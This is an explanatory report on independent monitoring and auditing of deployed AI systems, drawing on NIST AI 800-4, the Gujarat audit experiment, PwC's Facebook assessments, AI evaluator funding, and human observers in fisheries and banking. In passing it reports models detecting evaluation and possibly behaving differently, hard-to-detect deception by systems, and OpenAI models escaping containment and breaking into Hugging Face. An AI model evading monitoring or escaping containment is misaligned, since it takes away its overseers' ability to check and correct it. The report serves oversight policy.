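# Independent third-party monitoring of deployed AI systems: observers, logging and coverage gaps

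## What independent monitoring of a deployed AI system consists of

Independent monitoring of a deployed AI system means that a person or body outside the organisation responsible for the system watches it in real use and reports what it does. The outsider is the independent monitor, and the organisation is the monitored party. A system is deployed once people rely on it for actual work, whether they are members of the public, employees of a business that bought it, or staff at the company that built it. Governments have long monitored other industries, for example by putting observers on fishing boats and gauges in factory chimneys. Independent monitoring of AI is newer, and most outside scrutiny still happens before a system is deployed.

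The terminology of AI monitoring is unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to clarify it in report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026). The report defines monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, from the moment a system goes into at least partial working operation. This covers the system and the components it touches directly, but not the spread of AI through the economy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the purpose of monitoring as comparing real outcomes with earlier risk analyses and identifying risks that those analyses missed. Both descriptions include companies monitoring their own products, whereas independent monitoring is done only by outsiders.

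Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent is a language model that can look up orders, read the returns policy and send money. It handles one million sessions a month, where a session is one customer's whole conversation with it. The company that built the agent is the developer. A second company, the cloud host, runs it on its servers. The retailer, which put the agent to use, is the deployer. In one session, a customer writes that a $60 coat arrived torn and attaches a photograph. The agent finds the order, assesses the claim, and issues or refuses the refund.

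### Tests, audits, incident reports and self-monitoring

Before launch, the developer may have tested the agent on thousands of invented complaints. This is a pre-release evaluation, and it ends when real customers start using the agent.

Monitoring produces a continuous record, unlike an audit, which is done at intervals and gives an opinion as of a particular date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An Illinois law of July 2026 follows this model by requiring large AI developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent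 Verification Organizations*).

The line between monitoring and auditing is blurred, and people at NIST's workshops asked where it lay. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include continuous automated checks on whatever changes fast, with periodic examinations reserved for slower matters such as governance. A practical test is whether the arrangement would catch a fault that lasted from Tuesday to Friday. Monitoring might catch it, but a yearly audit would do so only if somebody had kept the records.

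Incident reporting starts when someone notices a harm. Public incident databases rely largely on media reports and public disclosures, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) credits them with surfacing events that companies' own monitoring may not make visible. These reports don't show how common a harm is. A regulator who received a hundred complaints about refused refunds would know that something was wrong with the agent, but not whether the true number of wrongful refusals was two hundred or twenty thousand, because nobody examined the sessions that produced no complaint.

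Most monitoring today is self-monitoring. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) explains, for instance, that the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a "post-market monitoring system". Deployers must monitor the system in use and keep its automatically generated logs, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Even with an excellent dashboard, a retailer that monitors its own system still decides what to count and whom to tell.

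### Why tests before release leave the question open

One reason to monitor a deployed system is that testing can miss rare faults. Suppose the refund agent reveals another customer's address in one session out of 50,000. A test of 2,000 sessions has about a 4% chance of producing the fault, and a 95% chance would require roughly 150,000 sessions. In use, at about a million sessions a month, the fault occurs about twenty times a month.

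That calculation makes the test look better than it is, because it assumes that invented sessions resemble real ones. Rao and colleagues point out that most evaluations take place in controlled settings, and that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Conditions also change after launch. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that users adapt to a system's outputs. Customers of the refund agent, for example, might learn from one another which phrases get refunds fastest, and a test written before launch could not include those phrases. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, add that connecting a model to other tools can extend its abilities in ways that are hard to predict.

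Test results have two further problems. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside tests. Results also go out of date when the developer updates the model or the retailer rewrites its returns policy, because the system in use then differs from the one that passed. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore tie every finding to a named version and setting, so that a pass for one retailer's agent would not apply to another's.

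### The six categories of NIST AI 800-4

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. For each one, the table gives the question behind it, an example of how it would apply to the refund agent, and a main difficulty that they report. The refund agent examples are not part of NIST's text.

| Category | Question | For the refund agent | Difficulty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of claims decided in line with the returns policy | Few reliable correct answers to compare against; gradual decline is hard to detect |
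| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages, payments that fail halfway | Logs lie scattered over distributed machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of good quality? | Whether customers understand a refusal | Little insight into who the users are and what they intend |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Faked photographs, instructions hidden in a message | Deceptive behaviour by the system itself is hard to detect |
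| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Consumer and privacy law | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups meet more refusals across many shops | Incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Other difficulties affect all six. The field has no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and companies share little information with one another or with the public. Human reviewers struggle to keep pace as systems spread to more users. Monitoring costs money, qualified staff are scarce, and competition pushes companies to move quickly. Workshop attendees also said that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events" and asked how to build lasting arrangements outside the company.

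These findings rest on practitioners' views. NIST staff held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, took notes without recording, and combined the results with a review of 87 papers published by June of that year. This method shows fairly well what people in the field found difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails, and the work predates much of the present use of agents. Human factors had the longest list of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that the topic is neglected.

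For the refund agent, the scattered logs and the lack of correct answers to check its decisions against probably matter most. Three companies each hold part of the log for each session, and a monitor who combined all the parts would still not know whether the coat was torn.

### Who holds what about one session

Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information about a system in use. Hosts usually know which businesses have adopted the model and how heavily they use it, and application providers usually know how people use each application. Information about the resulting harm or benefit has to come from incident reports, surveys of affected people and similar sources. Information about a single session is divided in much the same way.

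| Party | Holds | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The coat, the agent's messages, knowledge of whether the money came | The reason for a refusal; how the agent treated other people |
| Retailer (deployer) | The order, the payment, its instructions to the agent, later complaints; the conversation, if it chose to store it | How the developer trained and tested the model |
| Cloud host | The text passing in and out of the model, at least for a moment | Whether the decision was right; what happened afterwards |
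| Developer | Training methods, test results, known weaknesses | The session itself, where a separate host keeps it out |
| Independent monitor | Nothing, until someone grants access or it gathers evidence of its own | Everything else in this table |

How long the host keeps its copy depends on the model and on settings. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it stores nothing from models that permit zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, it keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that its own staff can review them, and it blocks customers who refuse this unless it has approved them for an exemption. AWS sends no copy to Anthropic, which developed both models, in either case. AWS's *Data protection* explains that developers cannot access the accounts in which Bedrock runs their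 models, so they cannot see the logs or customers' conversations.

A developer that hosts its own model sees more. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may include prompts and responses, but approved customers can have their content left out. Under either company's 30-day rule, a shopper who discovers after six weeks that her refund never arrived may find that only the retailer still has a record, if it made one.

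Sometimes the deployer cannot produce the record either. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete data on time, which hampered later audits. They propose legally requiring developers to share what they know with whoever evaluates the deployed system.

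### From observation to correction

A monitoring programme needs six stages to change anything. Someone or something must observe the session and record it. Someone must keep the record intact until a reviewer gets to it. The reviewer must decide what happened, which in the torn coat case means comparing the photograph, the policy and the agent's answer. The monitor must then report the finding, and somebody with authority over the agent must act on it by repaying the customer, correcting the instructions or switching the agent off.

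A fault gets corrected only if every stage works. If each of the six stages succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 53% of faults would be corrected. Success rates will differ between stages in real programmes, but a monitor that doubles its observation still gains little if its reviewers fall behind.

The monitor may be a government inspector, a contracted firm, or an embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside an AI company on its equipment. The findings may go to the monitored party itself, a regulator, a court, an insurer or the public, and each needs something different. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full findings to the company and to a body that supervises the evaluators, and a shorter statement to the public. They insist that findings are "evidence, not verdicts", meaning that the monitor establishes what the agent did and a regulator or court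 decides what should follow.

### The argument in four premises

The case for paying an outsider to do this work comes down to four claims.

1. The monitored party knows things about its system's conduct that outsiders do not.
2. It has reasons to report less than it knows.
3. An independent monitor would report what the monitored party leaves out.
4. Reports lead to correction.

The argument needs all of them, although monitoring might also do some good without any report, if people behave better because they expect one.

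The refund session was divided among three companies, which supports the claim about knowledge, and attendees at NIST's workshops complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring". The best reply is that the monitored party may also lack the information. Kalkar and colleagues observe that information about real-world use is often "not collected at all", in which case a monitor cannot obtain it.

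The retailer has conflicting interests in monitoring its refund agent. It will look hard for fraudulent claims that the agent paid, because they cost it money, but it may look less hard for honest claims that the agent refused, because refusing them saves it money. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar conflict in developers, who judge whether a system is safe enough to release while they compete to release it. But a company that conceals faults risks lawsuits and lost customers once the faults come out, so being open about them may cost it less.

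An outside monitor with no stake in the retailer's sales has less to lose by reporting wrongful refusals. But if the monitored party chooses and pays its monitor, the monitor has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis.

There is some evidence that reports lead to fixes. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Changes are easier to make at that stage than when a system is already handling a million sessions a month. Stein and colleagues report that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow it, and that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. However, nobody is obliged to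 act on a report. One workshop attendee asked NIST, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", and that question remains open for most deployed AI systems.

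## Independence: who appoints, pays and can dismiss the monitor

An outside monitor will report what the monitored party leaves out only if it can afford to lose business as a result. It might lose the current contract, the next one, or larger work elsewhere in the same company. Independence means freedom from several separate ties, and a monitor can be free of one but not another.

A monitor's independence depends mainly on who appoints and can dismiss it, who pays it, what other business it does with the monitored party, where its staff hope to work next, and who controls what it publishes. Suppose a state consumer agency chose a monitor for a retailer's AI refund agent and paid the monitor from public funds. The appointment and payment would raise no concerns, but the monitor could still lack independence if its parent firm sold the retailer stock-control software for fifty times the monitoring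 fee, two of its reviewers had applied for jobs with the agent's developer, or the retailer's lawyers could strike passages from the report.

Auditors' ties to the companies they audit have caused trouble before. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They expect shareholdings to be a particular problem in AI, because some qualified assessors used to work for AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares for some time. An AI model used as a reviewer can also have such a tie if the audited company built it.

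### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on appointment and payment comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An audit team visited three times a year, measured the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid it. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified teams every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees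 on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half carried on as before. For the other half, chosen at random, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
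2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

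Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants audited under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen.

Those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for fine particles in boiler smoke, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the re-checks, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that range just below it. If the auditors' readings had bunched there because plants cleaned up only as far as the law required, the re-checks would have shown the same bunching.

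Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued. For fine particles, 39% of audits under the reform gave readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

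About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again in both groups. Plants under the reform emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.4, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that honest reports led plants to cut pollution where a penalty was likely, and the regulator mostly penalized extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was under one and a half times the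 limit.

Because the four changes came as one package, the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy pay. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change may have had an effect of its own. But every reformed plant's auditor got the new terms at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take higher pay without working harder if nobody checked them, and re-checks would achieve little if auditors still won contracts through a reputation for leniency. A scheme that copied only the central pool might therefore not get the same results.

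The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might in time begin to collude with the auditors. They roughly estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, on assumptions they call strong.

Credit ratings offer some support from a very different market. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

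### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The settlement required Facebook to obtain an independent third-party assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) carried out the 2013, 2015 and 2017 assessments. Much of what is known about them comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that sued the FTC for the records. EPIC's complaints had helped to bring about the settlement.

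PwC's opinion on the two years to February 2017, made public as *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), is addressed to Facebook's management. In it, PwC evaluates management's own assertion that the company had a comprehensive privacy programme, based on "Company-specific criteria", and that its controls gave reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. PwC's opinion on the two years to February 2015 took the same form. EPIC describes the method as interviews with employees and observation of the controls, in person or online.

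PwC's opinion was favourable each time. During the 2013–2015 assessment period, the academic Aleksandr Kogan built an app that collected the data of as many as 87 million users, most of whom had never consented, and the data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook found out in late 2015, during the next assessment period, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook's data practices were A-OK* (2018). The FTC read the assessments and asked whether they had covered the companies Facebook was acquiring, but according to EPIC it accepted the written answers without further inquiry.

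PwC's next assessment, by contrast, was unfavorable. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes a report that PwC sent to Facebook in June 2019, covering the period since 2017. PwC could not complete the assessment, but wrote that if it had, it would have found the privacy controls not effective enough. Among other faults, Facebook had no properly designed process for handling incidents in which outsiders misused its data.

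PwC thus reached opposite conclusions about Facebook. It may have become stricter because the FTC had reopened its investigation and Congress was holding hearings, or because it had learned from the scandal where to look. In Gujarat, re-checks provided accurate readings to compare with the auditor's. Nobody did the same at Facebook, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the failure came from PwC's relationship with its client and how much from a method that relied on what Facebook said about itself.

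The 2019 settlement, which included a $5 billion penalty, dealt with both. The FTC explained that the assessor must now gather, sample and test evidence and may not rely primarily on what management asserts. Facebook still selects the assessor, according to the legal news service JD Supra, but the FTC must approve the choice and can remove the assessor. The *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019) gives the Justice Department the same right of approval. A privacy committee of Facebook's board, on which managers cannot sit, can dismiss the assessor only if the FTC agrees. This gives the assessor some protection against being dismissed for reporting problems.

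### Who pays AI evaluators

AI companies in 2026 have tried several arrangements at once. CNBC (2026) describes the evaluators as mostly small nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that were relatively unknown until late summer, when AI companies began asking for their help.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded largely by contributions. It received $13.6 million in 2024 and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. That month, two of its employees and a contractor helped report on how OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked for the investigation, but METR took no payment for it.

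A monitor that refuses fees from AI companies can still have less obvious ties to them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's own account of such ties. METR says it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with companies because they let it work with unreleased models and use their products without paying for all the computing power. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of the people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

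Transluce, another nonprofit, has similar terms for a six-week pilot inside OpenAI starting in December 2026. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends and may request redactions to the report. The two intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms still to be agreed. Even without a fee, Transluce therefore risks losing that work if the pilot goes badly for OpenAI.

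In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for their work directly because it was urgent. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. The conflict has the same structure as Arthur Andersen's at Enron, in that work for the client's commercial side could be worth more than the evaluation. Anthropic said that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

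Investor funding can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026. Its investors will expect revenue, and AI companies are an obvious potential source.

| Monitor | Who chose it | Who pays for the work | Ties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | Hope of being hired again |
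| Gujarat auditor, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Few; accuracy decides part of the pay |
| METR, on the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Not OpenAI | Access to unreleased models, subsidised computing, personal relationships |
| Transluce, pilot at OpenAI | Transluce and OpenAI, by agreement | Not OpenAI, apart from computing and equipment | A larger assessment planned for 2027 |
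| Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture's deal to promote Anthropic's tools |

Someone other than the monitored party picked the reformed auditors, and this most clearly set them apart. None of the three AI arrangements has this feature.

OpenAI cannot dismiss METR's staff, but it can dismiss its own employees who talk to outside evaluators. In the autumn of 2026 it fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding external assessors. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators who rely on insiders to point out problems will learn less if those insiders fear for their jobs.

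### Disclosing the terms and grading the assurance

Evaluators that cannot end all their ties can still disclose those that remain. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has issued a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It includes a list of questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions under which an evaluation is done. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily, and Transluce will use it to document its pilot.

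Such a disclosure can reveal how little time an evaluator had. For example, NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the model Astra before release, and that SecureBio got four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit. A reader of the disclosure can therefore discount the result, which would have been hard from the usual system card, the report a company publishes with a new model. But the standard did not increase SecureBio's time with the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

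Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that the public can judge how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word.

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI, by which they mean models no more than a year behind the most capable.
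- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and takes in the company's risks as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less on trust, until at the top the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Judged this way, PwC's early opinions on Facebook gave weak assurance whoever paid for them. But an auditor with deep access may still have a reason to soften its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues therefore add separate safeguards for independence: compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The proposal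 itself involves a conflict of interest, because its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would gain work if such audits spread.

### The White House Accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on the companies' safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company can choose its own evaluator and replace one whose findings it dislikes.

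The states have gone further. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, makes having an auditor mandatory, but the audits start only in 2028. NPR's statement in autumn 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluations was therefore accurate only for duties already in force. California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with a bill on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would recognise such organisations in federal law.

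Replacing a voluntary promise with a legal duty does not by itself make audits reliable. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and a plant that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Facebook's assessments were a condition of a federal order. In both cases the law ensured that reports were produced, but the reports were unreliable. A register of auditors has similar limits. Gujarat certified its auditors and could strike them off, but the threat had little effect while nobody re-measured their readings. The most important details of an AI audit law are who assigns the auditor, whether the company can dismiss it, and who checks a sample of its work.

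A legal duty has one clear advantage over the Accord. If every large developer must have an auditor, a company gains nothing by refusing, and the auditor gets some of the bargaining power that SecureBio lacked.

### Scarce expertise and pooled money

One objection to strict independence is that it would leave hardly anyone to do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the nonprofit that proposed independent verification organisations, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. Long waiting periods between jobs would further reduce the number of eligible people.

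This objection counts strongly against random assignment. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, the state had 42 audit firms, which offered to do more audits than the reformed system needed and all measured the same pollutants by the same procedures. AI evaluators are far less interchangeable, since a group that specialises in biology cannot stand in for one that studies deception by models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs.

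The objection is weaker against changing who pays, because an expert who once worked at an AI company can still be paid by someone else. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading companies contribute to a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million per company at mid-2025 spending levels. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and no assessor could stay with one company beyond a set period. The proposal also includes a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

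Such a fund would reproduce two parts of the Gujarat reform, outside selection and central payment. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund and an independent nonprofit run it. The fund's weak point is that a company that resented its assessor could stop contributing if contributions stayed voluntary. A compulsory levy would prevent that.

Government funding would end monitors' financial dependence on AI companies, but a government eager for its AI industry to grow might not welcome bad news either. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both political and commercial influence. Governments could play a smaller role by licensing evaluators. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. Under a licensing system, evaluators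 who did this could lose their licence, provided the licensing body could detect it.

Re-checks could provide independent oversight of evaluators, and they need fewer experts than full audits do. The engineering colleges in Gujarat re-measured only a fifth of the plant readings and did not audit those plants themselves. University researchers or a government institute could repeat a random sample of an AI evaluator's tests, as long as the law or the contract gave them access to the same systems.

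## Human observers

A monitor that the company cannot dismiss still needs a way to find out what happened. The oldest way is to send an observer, a person who is present where the activity takes place, such as a biologist on a fishing boat or an examiner stationed in a bank.

Suppose an observer spends a week in the office where the retailer's staff look after its AI refund agent. On the second day she notices that the staff keep a handwritten list of customers they have repaid themselves, because the agent rejects photographs taken in poor light. The log lists every claim the agent refused but omits these repayments, since nobody expected them. She can ask how long the staff have known about the problem and why they did not tell the developer. She can also use context to interpret what the log does include. A burst of refusals on Thursday afternoon looks in the log like a fault, but the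 shift supervisor may explain that forty people had sent in the same photograph of a coat.

Airlines collect detailed electronic data from their flights but also put observers in cockpits. Flight data are limited to "what" happened as opposed to "why", according to *Airline LOSA*, a page by TACG, a company that offers this kind of observation. The US Federal Aviation Administration likewise wants observers of mechanics and ramp workers to describe the conditions around those workers, so that readers can understand their conduct in context (FAA, 2011).

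### A fisheries observer's trip

Fishing crews throw some of their catch back into the sea, so an official on the quay never sees it. Bycatch, the fish and other animals that a crew catches unintentionally, may include sharks, turtles and seabirds. Observers are usually the only source of information, other than the fishermen themselves, about bycatch and how a crew has set up its gear.

In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) oversees the observer programmes. Observers generally have an education in biology, and the programme trains them and supplies most of their equipment. It then assigns each observer to a vessel, though boats and plans often change at the last minute. A trip may last from a day to three months.

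At sea, the observer records the fishing activity, the gear and the catch. She usually cannot count everything, so she takes samples. Suppose a trawler brings up 20 tonnes of fish in one haul. She fills baskets from different parts of the catch, 400 kilograms in all, then sorts the fish by species and weighs each pile. If 6 kilograms, or 1.5% of the sample, are halibut, she estimates that the whole haul contained about 300 kilograms.

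Sampling works much less well for rare species. If a haul of 10,000 fish includes five from a protected species, a random sample of 300 has about a 14% chance of containing any of them. An observer looking for rare animals does better to watch the whole net come aboard, if she can stand where she sees all of it.

When a fisheries observer returns to land, programme staff debrief her about unusual events, violations she saw, safety problems and any hardship she suffered. The debriefing lets staff ask about an odd number while she still remembers the haul, and lets her speak away from the crew. Her figures then go into the regional database that managers use to monitor fishing quotas.

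Fishery observers work for a government agency or a contractor, which in the US may be a private firm such as Saltwater Inc. or A.I.S., Inc. Funding varies even within one region. In Alaska, vessels that must always carry an observer hire one through an approved contractor, which they pay directly. Vessels that need an observer only on some trips pay a fee based on the value of their catch, and the government uses the money to hire a contractor. The direct arrangement resembles Gujarat's old audit system because the boat's owner pays the firm that supplies the observer. But NOAA trains and debriefs the observers and holds their data, which makes it harder for a contractor to please a client with false figures.

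Fisheries observers have no enforcement powers. Some programmes use them only for science, chiefly to estimate fish stocks. Others also have them check the captain's logbook against what they saw and record any rule violations, which officials with legal powers can then pursue. An observer can therefore live alongside a crew without having to police it, although the crew may know that the observer's notes could lead to a fine.

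### Danger and dependence at sea

One observer cannot see everything on a boat that fishes around the clock. If the crew hauls in the net every four hours, an observer who works a 12-hour shift sees three of the day's six hauls. She can break up her sleep to see more, but she will be tired when she sorts the fish. She also cannot see what the crew throws over the rail while she is taking samples below deck.

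An observer on a fishing vessel also depends on the crew she is watching. They feed her, tell her when the net is coming up and help her reach the catch. If she falls ill or feels threatened, she may have to ask the captain to call for help.

This dependence leaves observers open to harassment, threats and bribes. US fisheries law forbids assaulting, intimidating, sexually harassing or bribing an observer. But an observer with three weeks left on the same boat has good reason to delay a complaint or never make one, so counts of reported harassment are probably too low.

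The Association for Professional Observers (APO), a non-governmental organisation that supports observer programmes, said in January 2022 that 12 fishing-boat observers had died around the world since 2009. It also called for publication of the post-mortem results for Arnold Latu, an observer who died on a boat in Tongan waters in September 2021. Without knowing the causes of death and the number of observers at sea, we cannot tell from this count whether observing is more dangerous than fishing. An unexplained death can still affect monitoring, because other observers cannot tell whether their colleague died by accident or because of something he saw.

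A frightened observer is likely to record less, so measures that protect observers also protect the data. For example, some programmes in the Pacific give observers their own satellite device so they can call for help without going through the captain.

### Examiners inside banks

Bank supervisors give their examiners much more power. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. These examiners have a legal right to see the banks' records. If they find a serious weakness, the OCC can order the bank to correct it and fine the bank if it doesn't comply. Banks pay for this through compulsory fees to the OCC, but they cannot choose or dismiss their examiners.

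Examiners who stay in one bank learn how its business works and which people to ask. They can check in June whether managers did what they promised in March, which is difficult for an examiner who visits for two weeks a year.

However, bank staff are less open with examiners who have the power to punish. A trader who admits a mistake to an examiner may cause trouble for the bank and for himself, so the bank has a reason to send the examiner's questions through its lawyers. Examiners who stay at one bank for a long time may also come to see things as its managers do, so supervisors rotate them. The public learns little from this work because most findings are confidential by law.

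Even a large team with legal powers can miss a serious problem. JPMorgan Chase had dozens of resident examiners in 2012, but they had not looked closely at the unit whose London traders lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives that year.

Supervisors must also decide when to examine a bank and when to wait. In spring 2026, banks were dealing with software weaknesses that Anthropic's model Mythos had exposed. Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026) reports that US regulators delayed some cyber examinations to give the banks more time to understand the technology, while the OCC tried out Mythos itself. The delay freed the banks' security staff to work on the weaknesses, but it also postponed an outside check just when the banks had learned how much they needed to fix.

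### Observers in the cockpit

Aviation has a form of monitoring that involves no punishment, the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). A trained observer sits in the jumpseat, a spare cockpit seat, during ordinary scheduled flights and records the difficulties the crew meets (such as bad weather or delays), the errors it makes, and how it handles both.

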